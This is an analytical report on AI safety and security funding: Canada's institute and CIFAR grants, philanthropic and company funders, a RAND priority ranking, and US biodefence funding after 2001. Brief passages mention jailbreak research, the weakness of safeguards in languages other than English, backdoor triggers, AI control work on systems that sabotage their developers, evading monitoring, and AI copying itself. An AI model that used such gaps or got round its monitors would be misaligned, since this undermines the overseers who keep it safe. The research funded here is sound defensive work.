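A dash means that a detail is missing, not that a government spent nothing. The entries for the EU, Singapore, Japan, France and India date from 2024, when Araujo and colleagues found the Japanese and French budgets unclear. Most of the sums were for setting up an institution, so we can learn little from them about grants to outsiders. Canada is the exception, and its grants can be properly compared with Britain's.

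French uses *sécurité* for both safety and security, so institutes' names can be ambiguous in translation. CIFAR's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) includes a quotation, apparently translated from French, that calls the new body "The Canadian Institute for Artificial Intelligence Security". According to the encyclopedia entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, France created a national institute for AI evaluation and *sécurité* on 31 January 2025. This was two weeks before Britain renamed its institute, but the word *sécurité* doesn't show that France adopted a security framing first.

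### Canada's two streams

The Canadian government launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 and split its research between two bodies, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The National Research Council, a government research body, runs projects that serve government priorities "like cybersecurity". By late 2025 it had started 13, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robots and the risks of autonomous agents. CIFAR, a research charity supported by governments and private donors, received C$27 million for projects that researchers propose themselves.

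Canada's plans included security from the beginning, but the government kept it largely separate from the grants to outside researchers. The institute's official page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists risks such as impersonation and fraud using AI-made content, and systems that are dangerous or "hinder human oversight". Hindering oversight is an alignment problem, and CIFAR names alignment as one of the institute's priority research areas, while none of the American centre's six duties mentions it by name.

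CIFAR's programme is meant to cover an unusually wide range of risks. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) lists bias, discrimination, disinformation, cyber-attacks, unreliable answers and the loss of human control. However, the co-directors planned to begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025).

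### Who judges the Canadian proposals

An eleven-member Research Council advises CIFAR and helps judge the proposals. Nicolas Papernot, who studies computer security and privacy, and Catherine Régis, a law professor, direct the programme and sit on the council. The other members include specialists in robust machine learning, online harm and the ethics of technology. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists nobody from an intelligence or defence agency.

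Ten of the council's eleven members hold positions at CIFAR, the National Research Council or one of Canada's three national AI institutes (Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton). CIFAR also took its first research priorities from the international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila. The British government relied on the next edition of that report when it explained its institute's new name, so one group of scientists helped shape both programmes.

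CIFAR announced its first ten grants in June 2025, worth C$100,000 each for one year. According to the descriptions in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025), every team included someone from one of the three national institutes and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a researcher whom CIFAR already supported. Sheila McIlraith, a member of the council, led one of the teams. She presumably stayed out of the decision on her own proposal, but the council was still choosing among colleagues. Myers's work on targeted grants would also lead one to expect recipients already close to the field, since C$100,000 is far too little to draw people in from a distant one.

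### What the first grants paid for

Three of the ten projects assume a human adversary. Matthew Taylor and Brian McQuinn are building CIPHER, a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference in domestic politics. Another team is designing defences against people who insert false information into knowledge graphs, the structured stores of facts behind some search engines and chatbots. Gauthier Gidel is developing a way to automatically find inputs that get past a language model's safeguards.

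Four other projects concern alignment or human oversight. Gillian Hadfield has AI agents debate one another to assess and improve how they reason about social norms. Bengio is training a model to infer the hidden reasons behind what people and AI systems write, as a step towards a monitor for AI agents. McIlraith wants to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules that people can read and an agent must follow. Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Jin Guo are studying how software engineers can stay in control when AI writes much of the code.

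The remaining three are closer to product safety. One aims to stop image generators from reproducing private data or explicit material, and another covers tests for robots, self-driving cars and coding systems. In the third, Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for autonomous chemistry laboratories, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a digital copy of the laboratory.

A security agency could have funded several of these projects without any change to their methods. Foreign interference is a threat from hostile states, AISI has its own team that attacks models' safeguards, and debate is one of the alignment methods AISI favours. The Canadians described CIPHER as work on misinformation, but a British official could have described it as work on national resilience.

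### A call for social scientists

CIFAR's next call produced a much clearer difference. In October 2025, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited proposals of up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. The lead researcher had to work at a Canadian university and be an expert in the social sciences or humanities. The council and outside experts scored the proposals like this:

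| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential societal impact | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

Applicants to CIFAR's call did not have to show any use for national security, though the same is true of the UK's Alignment Project. The call stood out because CIFAR asked how to reduce global inequalities in the governance of AI, what value alignment means in different cultures, and what researchers can learn from the history of "our rhetoric, ideas, and practices" around safety. A security ministry would probably not fund scholars to question the idea of safety it was trying to enforce.

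The budget rules also influenced the methods. Computing power could make up at most 20 percent of a project's costs, or C$14,000 a year at the maximum grant. That is enough for experiments with existing chatbots but not for training large models. The Alignment Project, by comparison, paid an average of about £450,000 per project and had up to £5 million in cloud credits to offer.

CIFAR had expected to fund up to six projects and chose eight, worth just over C$1 million together. This time only three of the eight teams named anyone from the three national AI institutes, judging by Davidson (2026), *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. Although the programme's name and official purpose were the same in both rounds, changing who could lead a project and what they should study was enough to bring in new people.

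Some of the eight projects have no obvious British or American equivalent. Victoria Lemieux and her colleagues are working with Indigenous communities on a way for those communities to govern AI themselves. Their approach combines the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources with the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace, and they will test it in a real community. Other teams are studying how to certify AI systems for professional roles and how to improve models' grasp of social institutions.

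Other projects overlap with work in Britain. One team uses mechanism design, as Bergemann and Morris do in the Alignment Project, to let communities steer how a model behaves. One of its tools is quadratic voting, in which each person has a fixed number of credits and uses n² of them to cast n votes on the same option. Casting three votes takes nine credits, so people can show that they care strongly about something, but only by giving up influence elsewhere. In a project on AI persuasion, which AISI also studies, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik are testing whether repeated conversations with a chatbot change voters' attitudes more than a single one.

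Alignment researchers use "deceptive alignment" for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals during training. In a project on health care, Michael Inzlicht's team uses the term more loosely, for chatbots whose displays of empathy lead people to trust them too much. This is a real problem, but a funder that counted grants by keyword would misclassify the project.

### Dialects and languages

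CIFAR also funds two larger projects, which it calls Solution Networks, at C$700,000 each over two years. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes both. One team is making a free tool to help courts recognise fake evidence and AI-written documents. Maura Grossman, who co-directs the project, wants the tool to show when a result is uncertain, because a wrong one could send someone to prison.

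The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, so a website that relies on them may censor harmless posts. Researchers in Canada and Nigeria are building the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, with Nigerian citizens helping to check the data. Canada's agency for development research shares the cost. The British government said its institute would not focus on this kind of bias research, and it isn't among CAISI's duties either.

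Singapore's work on languages is a less clear case. Its Digital Trust Centre began in 2022, before any country had an AI safety institute, and the government gave it that role in 2024. ISED reports that Singapore has led international tests of models in several languages, with Canada contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Languages do not appear in CAISI's official duties, but the UK led these tests together with Singapore, so British officials evidently thought they were suitable work for a security institute.

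A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Telugu. An attacker with a translation program could exploit this weakness, which would also leave Telugu speakers with less protection than English speakers. A security institute and a fairness researcher might therefore run the same tests but choose different languages. An agency worried about attackers would start with the languages in which safeguards fail most badly, while one worried about fairness would start with the most widely spoken ones.

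### The international network

Ten governments and institutions launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations that aim "to advance AI safety", explain risks and suggest solutions. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) dates the announcement of the new name to 8 December.

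The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the name change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change may also have had a diplomatic reason. The UK and the US had dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names earlier that year, while Canada had not, and every member could support measurement whatever it thought of the word "safety". All ten members remained, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025).

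But the network's members still have to choose which risks to measure. In July 2025, AISI reported on a joint exercise in which institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-security threats. Most of these are risks that a security agency would recognise. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI). This research is close to the watermarking work that the American institute dropped from its programme, so the network has also given its members a way to continue that work.

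Shared tools could bring the institutes' work closer together than a shared name does. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use in April 2024, and published dozens of tests for it that November. A small institute can save a lot of time by starting with these, and others can then check and compare its results. Common tools also reduce each institute's random errors, but institutes that use the same tests will overlook the same behaviour, so their remaining errors will be more correlated.

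The UK is near the centre of the bilateral agreements. It signed agreements with the US, Canada and a French research institute in 2024. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings and good evaluation practice with the Australian institute, and in June the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on "advanced AI safety and security". Canada also has an agreement with Australia. Influence can run in both directions, as the language tests with Singapore suggest, but the UK is in the best position to spread its views because it coordinates the network and writes much of its software.

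### Security reaches the Canadian institute

The UK and Canada called their 2024 agreement the Science of AI Safety Partnership. When they renewed it in October 2026, they called it a partnership on AI security (ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)). They plan to work on common security standards and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They will also share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand.

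The Canadian AI Safety Institute kept its name, but outsiders will not be able to see what it learns through intelligence channels or whether that information changes which risks it takes seriously. In June 2026, by contrast, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) had announced that the institute would expand its ability to carry out "transparent evaluations" of AI models. The national strategy he launched included C$50 million for the institute, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*.

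The institute then received money for security research in response to a cyber-attack. On 3 December 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave it C$2 million to study cyber-defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, the government had disclosed an AI-enabled attack on some of its systems. A breach of an online export control system had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations and about 125,000 documents. The new research will cover AI-enabled attacks, earlier detection and the security of AI agents.

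One attack led to C$2 million in funding, almost as much as the C$2.4 million that CIFAR awarded to all its projects in 2025. The new money didn't necessarily reduce funding for those projects. If Canada's AI safety institute spends it through its government-directed stream, CIFAR's council can keep choosing projects as before, which is a practical advantage of having two streams. In the UK, a single institute both runs the security tests and oversees the choice of alignment grants.

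### One laboratory, many reasons

The largest Canadian and German grant had yet another justification. On 16 September 2026, the two governments promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit. According to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), Canada is to provide C$150 million and Germany €100 million. The combined amount is several times the total funding of the Alignment Project, which also gave LawZero a grant.

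Ministers justified it mainly by sovereignty, meaning that a country should not depend on foreign companies for important technology. In LawZero's announcement (2026), Solomon said that Canada was strengthening its "sovereign AI capacity" and would build safe AI "on Canadian terms". Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, mentioned good jobs. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, praised an alternative to "potentially uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and then mentioned technological sovereignty. In February, he had given much the same reason for cooperating on AI security and computing power, in the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).

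The sovereignty argument affected how LawZero will operate, but there is no sign that it changed the research question. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and use dedicated computers in Canada, which two Canadian companies will supply. Bengio's C$100,000 grant from CIFAR, his British grant and the C$300 million all support closely related ideas about an honest AI system that can monitor less trustworthy ones. Governments have therefore funded this line of work in the name of public trust, collective security and national sovereignty.

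Philanthropists funded LawZero before most of the governments did. Its earlier backers include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The chip company NVIDIA also contributed. With the three governments, LawZero has nine funders. If most of them relied on Bengio's reputation or on each other's confidence in him, their support is much weaker evidence than nine independent judgments, though they could all still be right. The governments did not simply copy the industry, since LawZero's approach is quite unlike that of the leading AI companies, which are racing to build agents that pursue goals.

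Canada's wording does seem to go with different projects among its smaller grants. A programme about public trust funded work on Pidgin, courts and Indigenous governance that a security programme would probably have left out, although AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants, opened before the institute changed its name, included a few similar projects. But CIFAR's first 20 projects cost about C$3.4 million in total, and Canada's share of the LawZero money is more than 40 times that. Canada also put C$1 million into the UK's Alignment Project, as much as its first ten Catalyst grants combined. Australia contributed too, and both governments accepted a selection process run by a security institute for that money.

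BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to stay "insulated from market and government pressures". It now depends heavily on the Canadian and German governments, which expect it to provide jobs, domestic computing and technological independence. LawZero would struggle to meet those expectations if its research showed that the safest course was to build nothing, or to share everything with a foreign rival.

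## Philanthropic and company funders on CBRN and cyber risks

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding work on engineered pandemics and advanced AI in 2015, eight years before any government had an AI safety institute. The foundation grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and has strong ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find how to do the most good with limited money. Security agencies worry about several of the same dangers, though they and the foundation may not have reached that view independently.

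### How the foundation chose pandemics and AI

In 2014 the foundation's staff were looking for risks that could worsen humanity's long-term future. Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, judged the candidates by their importance, how few others were working on them, and whether money could help.

He gave most natural disasters a low rank. If nature gave humanity a 10 percent chance of dying out every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 30 such periods would be only

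0.9^30 ≈ 4%

Our species is roughly that old, so the natural risk is probably much lower. Berger acknowledged a weakness in this argument, which is that nobody would be around to observe it if our species had died out. Still, new technologies lack even this track record.

Berger ranked biosecurity first, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) second, and AI third. His colleague Holden Karnofsky rated AI considerably higher. Berger did not see AI-enabled crime or accidents as global catastrophes, but thought "powerful autonomous agents" could conceivably cause one. The foundation's interest in AI therefore started with loss of control, and much of the misuse that governments now emphasise fell below its threshold for a global catastrophe.

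In 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI a higher priority after recommending a grant of about $1.2 million to support the Future of Life Institute's work on it. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* reports that the foundation then filled a full-time biosecurity post and began a trial with Daniel Dewey on AI.

Berger wanted to hear from more critics before committing to these causes. As far as he could tell, most people who compared catastrophic risks had links to effective altruism, so he was hearing mainly from the foundation's own circle.

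### Expected deaths and threats to the state

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, show how this kind of ranking works for bioweapons. One of their three methods uses a pattern in past terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times less likely. Expected deaths, meaning the number killed multiplied by the probability, therefore rise as attacks get larger. They extended the pattern to find the share of attacks that would kill more than 5 billion people:

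(5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

"Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" (2017) assumes one biological attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks killing more than five billion people would end in extinction. It estimates an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, or about 10,000 expected deaths a year in a population of 7 billion. For ordinary biological crime and terrorism, it assumes one incident a year with at most tens of deaths. The difference in expected deaths is far larger if future generations are counted.

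Extrapolating from attacks that killed a handful of people to one that kills 5 billion is a big leap, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer their figures only as orders of magnitude. Another of their methods gives an annual risk as low as 1.6 in 100 million, or about 110 expected deaths a year. At that level, the case for spending on extinction risks depends much more on how much one values people not yet born.

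A security agency's duty is to one country, so it can't dismiss small attacks just because larger ones account for most of the expected harm. An engineered pathogen that spread worldwide would threaten both that country and humanity as a whole, so it ranks near the top whether the priority is national security or humanity's long-run future. The long-run case for prioritizing cyber-attacks is weaker. They can shut down hospitals or power stations, but few would threaten humanity's future unless they set off something larger, such as a war or the escape of a dangerous AI system.

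The two approaches differ more on other issues:

| Issue | Ranking by expected deaths and the long-run future | Ranking by threats to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | A leading concern, because the harm could be global | A security risk in Britain, but not among the US centre's duties |
| Attack on a single country | Important mainly if it could spread or escalate | A central responsibility |
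| Competition with China | Important if it changes the chance of a catastrophe | A reason to measure and protect a national lead |
| Open-weight models | A concern wherever they come from, since anyone can remove the safeguards | A particular concern when a rival country's companies release them |

Power cuts illustrate the second row. Berger did not include geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances caused by the sun, among his leading contenders. One source he cited suggested that a severe storm might cut power to about 10 percent of the US population for between two weeks and two years. A government would be unlikely to give a low rank to a hostile cyber-attack with the same result.

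States still matter in the long-run view. Open Philanthropy asked for research on the chance of a great-power war and on laboratory leaks from state weapons programmes. It wanted to use this research to estimate the probability of a worldwide biological catastrophe, whereas a defence ministry would also want to know who was likely to win the war.

### What recent calls asked for

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 research areas. Its main worry was that AI systems might pursue goals "that no one gave them". It admitted that the list was biased towards areas its own evaluators knew.

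The detailed criteria show that a philanthropic funder and a security agency can want different research on the same topic. Open Philanthropy (2025) included backdoors among its eight favourite areas but gave lower priority to detecting and repairing tampered models, the two tasks in IARPA's TrojAI programme, because they were so difficult. It preferred methods that catch a backdoor as it activates. It also wanted triggers that consist of a whole situation, unlike the fixed phrases in TrojAI's round on large language models.

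The foundation wrote that it was "more interested in safety" than in security when it came to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its developer's rules. It used "safety" to mean misbehaviour that nobody is trying to cause. Its reasons for funding unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model, covered both safety and security. A model without knowledge of virology could not help someone build a bioweapon, and one without knowledge of how companies monitor AI systems would be less able to evade that monitoring.

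Coefficient Giving pays for most of its work on biological misuse through a separate programme. In its call for biosecurity proposals, it expected to award more than $100 million in grants in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It was worried that AI would help people make new bioweapons, and that capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. It also mentioned mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. The programme has given more than $260 million since it began, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

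The AI Safety Fund's topics are closer to those of the security agencies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and it had over $10 million. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that took over the fund after its first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund invited proposals on biosecurity, cyber-security, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. Judging by their titles and the organisations involved, four projects concern biology, three cyber-security, three scheming or the oversight of AI agents, and one robustness.

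Schmidt Sciences has a more general focus. Its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sought technical research to help people understand, predict and control the risks of the most advanced AI. It offered up to $1 million, or $1–5 million and more for larger projects, over one to three years. Applicants could be anywhere in the world, and the aim was broad enough to include work on misuse or misalignment.

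AI companies also set priorities through their safety frameworks, in which they plan stronger safeguards for models that reach dangerous levels of capability. In 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind's covered CBRN weapons, cyber-attacks and the use of AI for AI research, and had a separate approach to models that deceive their developers.

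| Topic | Coefficient Giving | AI Safety Fund | Company thresholds in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Own programme, and unlearning | Own call, four grants | All three companies |
| Cyber misuse | Mentioned under unlearning | Own call, three grants | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Control, scheming and oversight | Several favourite areas | Three grants | Google DeepMind, in part |
| Backdoors | Favourite area | No evident grant | None |
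| Interpretability | Several areas | No evident grant | None |
| Synthetic content | Not in the AI safety call | Own call, no evident grant | None |
| AI that automates AI research | A reason for urgency, not a research area | No evident grant | All three companies |
| Competition with China | Not in the AI safety call | No evident grant | None |

Biological misuse is the only topic in the table that every funder and company treats as a priority, and the one on which the expected-deaths and security rankings agree most. Coefficient Giving and the defence agencies both fund work on interpretability and backdoors. The companies set no thresholds for either, though thresholds measure what a model can do, so they aren't an obvious way to promote interpretability.

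### Little philanthropic money for cyber research

The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) provides good evidence that philanthropists don't simply copy governments, which spend a lot on the risk of AI-enabled cyber-attacks. The Forum, a non-profit that works on international cooperation, and the French safety centre CeSIA consulted researchers and funders in ten countries. They estimated philanthropic funding for AI safety and security at around $200 million a year and found that almost none of it went to work that overlaps with cyber-security.

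The AI Safety Fund's grants fit this finding. If its three cyber projects received average-sized grants, those grants totaled about $1.4 million, less than 1 percent of one year's philanthropic funding. Companies also provided some of that money.

The two fields also developed with different donors. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on cyber policy between 2014 and 2023, when it ended the programme as planned. It was one of the few large philanthropic funders of cyber-security, while governments and industry paid for most of the technical research. The Forum argues that AI safety funders started with questions that had no "live adversary". Such questions can wait for an annual round of grants, but an assessment of what attackers can do with AI may be out of date within months. An American philanthropy's representative told the Forum that five months from a call to payment was probably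 the best case.

The Forum has an interest in finding this gap, because it is recruiting funders for a programme to fill it. Its map of donors is also illustrative rather than complete. But a few missing grants are unlikely to explain the difference in scale, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend over $100 million on biosecurity in 2026. The difference is roughly what one would expect if funders ranked risks by expected deaths and effects on the long-run future, which suggests that they choose priorities for their own reasons.

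The gap may be closing. In July 2026 Hewlett announced a five-year, $100 million programme on technology and security, with AI-enabled threats to critical infrastructure as a core priority. In May, more than 100 AI safety researchers meeting in Singapore had put cyber misuse ahead of biosecurity in their advice to policymakers. Philanthropists could therefore move closer to the security agencies' priorities without imitating the agencies, because AI systems have become much better at cyber-attacks.

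### People and ideas in common

The two groups' judgments are hardest to separate in biosecurity. The US government funded this area first, spending nearly $6 billion in 2012, when there was little philanthropic money, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*. GiveWell concluded that a new donor would probably concentrate on advocacy because the government was so heavily involved.

The foundation then tried to influence that government. Open Philanthropy's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense — General Support (2016)* explains a $1.3 million grant to a panel led by two senior politicians, Tom Ridge and Joseph Lieberman. The foundation saw "substantial overlap" between US biodefence goals and its own, though they were "not perfectly aligned". By then, bills in Congress contained language that matched two of the panel's three main recommendations. Officials who later agree with the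 foundation about biosecurity may therefore be partly repeating advice that it paid for.

People have also moved between these organisations. Jaime Yassif, the foundation's biosecurity officer at the time of that grant, later became a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane, 2023), which she co-wrote there, is about discouraging states from developing bioweapons. Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the risk of extinction in 2017, now directs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme. Jake Mendel, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, used to be a researcher at Apollo Research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Apollo also won one of the AI Safety Fund's 11 grants.

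Jason Matheny's career connects more of the groups. He directed IARPA until 2018, the year before it presented TrojAI. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, with money from Open Philanthropy. After working in the Biden White House, he became head of RAND, a think tank that advises the US government on security. Open Philanthropy has also funded RAND's work on AI and biosecurity. IARPA, Open Philanthropy and RAND therefore had ties to one another, though these don't show that Matheny brought one funder's mistakes to another.

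Some funders have also supported programmes jointly. In 2023 the NSF launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme of university research, with money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. The NSF presented it as research on the safety of systems that learn, without a national-security justification. Counting the NSF and Open Philanthropy as separate supporters of the resulting projects would count one joint decision twice. Schmidt Sciences also backed both the AI Safety Fund and the UK's Alignment Project.

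In work on AI control, researchers at Redwood Research described a method for testing whether developers could safely use an AI system that was trying to sabotage them. Open Philanthropy cited this work as the model for its funding call on control research, and the UK institute recommended Redwood's research ideas to applicants.

A shortage of people with the necessary expertise is a reasonable explanation for much of the overlap in staff and advisers between funders, and it does not imply a failure of independence. Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum that few people had experience in both machine learning and practical cyber-security, and that AI companies attracted them with higher pay and better computers. A funder that excluded everyone with ties to another funder might be left with reviewers who could not judge the proposals.

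However, the Forum points out that the field grew after 2016 largely because one foundation supported fellowships, university grants and new organisations. That foundation's preferences therefore probably affected who became an expert.

### How a small group ranked the priorities for AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to produce an agenda for the whole field. Most of them work at RAND or at Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for laboratories and governments. Their definition of AI security covers the protection of models from theft, the effects of AI on cyber-attacks, and the containment of AI agents that might be malicious.

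Their selection process shows how small the pool of willing experts can be. They invited 30 people to initial interviews and spoke to five, including one American and one British official. With those interviews, they drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. They then recruited 14 people for a workshop, mainly through professional networks. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Participants added ideas and scored each project's importance, and seven other experts estimated the effort it would take. Two researchers counted how many existing efforts had the same aim. The final calculation for each project was

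cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The division by existing efforts reduces the score of a crowded area, much like Berger's test in 2014. Here are six of the 68 projects:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats for AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
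| Frameworks for governing what AI agents can do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Security audits of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Provable limits on what unaligned AI can do | 35.20 | 0.03 |
| A public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

A national strategy against foreign theft ranked first for importance, as one would expect in a security ranking, but one or two changed scores could reorder the top projects. Participants gave scores from 1 to 5, which were converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. If all 14 participants scored a project and one of them changed a 4 to a 5, its average would rise by 90/14, or about 6.4 points. The first and third projects are less than one point apart, and two such changes would lift the tenth project, at 35.20, above the first.

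Gekker and colleagues acknowledge these limits and disclose their conflicts of interest. Irregular helped design the method and sells services, such as security audits, that several of the recommendations would promote. RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured those interests. The workshop's rules kept participants anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many had worked for or received money from the same funders.

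The agenda also has ties to the people and organisations above. Its authors thank Matheny and include Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, who advises the UK's Alignment Project. Two other authors, Nicole Nichols and Sella Nevo, had helped write a 2025 research agenda for Schmidt Sciences on securing AI agents.

Two of the ten most important projects were originally labelled "AI Control". In the published agenda, the project on governing what agents can do became "permission frameworks", and the project on stopping an unaligned AI from taking actions such as copying itself to another computer became "formal verification of security properties". A funder who read only the new headings could easily mistake both projects for ordinary cyber-security.

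## US biodefence funding after 2001 as a measured precedent

Most government grants for AI safety are too recent to compare what grantees worked on before and after receiving them. Biodefence, or research on protecting people from biological weapons, has a much longer record. In the autumn of 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The Bush administration responded with a large increase in research on countermeasures, which both parties in Congress supported.

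Much of the money went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH. According to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), its biodefence budget rose from $33 million in 2000 to $1.66 billion in 2005, or from 2 to 39 percent of its total budget. Such a jump is rare. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces economist Bhaven Sampat's comparison of NIH institutes' budgets in 1980 and 2010, in which most changed slowly and NIAID was the one major outlier, first because of AIDS and then because of bioterrorism.

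NIAID funded at least 60 major biodefence initiatives between 2002 and 2004, according to its staff's account in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. They included eight regional research centres and the construction of 11 high-security laboratories.

### The microbiologists' count

On 4 March 2005, the journal *Science* published an open letter from more than 700 microbiologists to Elias Zerhouni, director of the NIH. They called the emphasis on biodefence "a misdirection of NIH priorities" and said it had caused a crisis in their field. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. According to The Daily Princetonian's *Biologists criticize NIH focus* (2005), every signatory had served on one of two NIH review groups for microbiology or won grants through them. They therefore knew the field well but also had an interest in restoring its funding.

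The signatories counted NIAID grants in a public database of project summaries and compared the five financial years from 1996 to 2000 with the period from 2001 to January 2005. The second period was eight months shorter, so the last column below gives their totals as yearly rates.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
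| Listed bioweapon agents, such as anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes, which biologists study to learn how cells work in general | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

NIAID objected that the periods compared were unequal. Correcting for this makes both declines smaller, but grants for model microbes still fell by about a third.

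### What the reply answered

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, responded that the biodefence money was new and had not come from other NIH programmes. He said that if the NIH had refused it, other departments would have spent it for similar purposes without the NIH's usual review process (California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*). NIAID published a detailed reply on 17 March.

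The budget figures support Fauci. NIAID's non-biodefence spending grew by 52 percent between 2000 and 2005, about the same as the 50 percent growth in the NIH's non-biodefence budget. Early in the expansion, Fauci did take $233 million from existing NIAID grants to help pay for an anthrax vaccine, but there is little sign that biodefence reduced the total available for other research.

The reply was weaker on model microbes. NIAID pointed out that the signatories had used data from only four review panels, when 30 panels were reviewing its grants on bacterial physiology by 2004. The number of such grants across all these panels rose sharply once the biodefence money arrived. But this total includes biodefence grants, so it could have risen even while research on harmless model bacteria shrank.

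NIAID also reported that its research grants outside biodefence rose from 3,168 in 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, while biodefence grants rose from 82 to 887. It attributed the fall to the rising cost of each grant when its budget growth had slowed. This is plausible because the average grant outside biodefence grew from about $367,000 to $495,000 a year.

However, these totals include grants that NIAID had awarded years earlier, so they lag behind changes in priorities. In 2004, biodefence made up 18 percent of all the grants NIAID was supporting but 27 percent of the new awards. New awards are therefore a better early sign of a shift.

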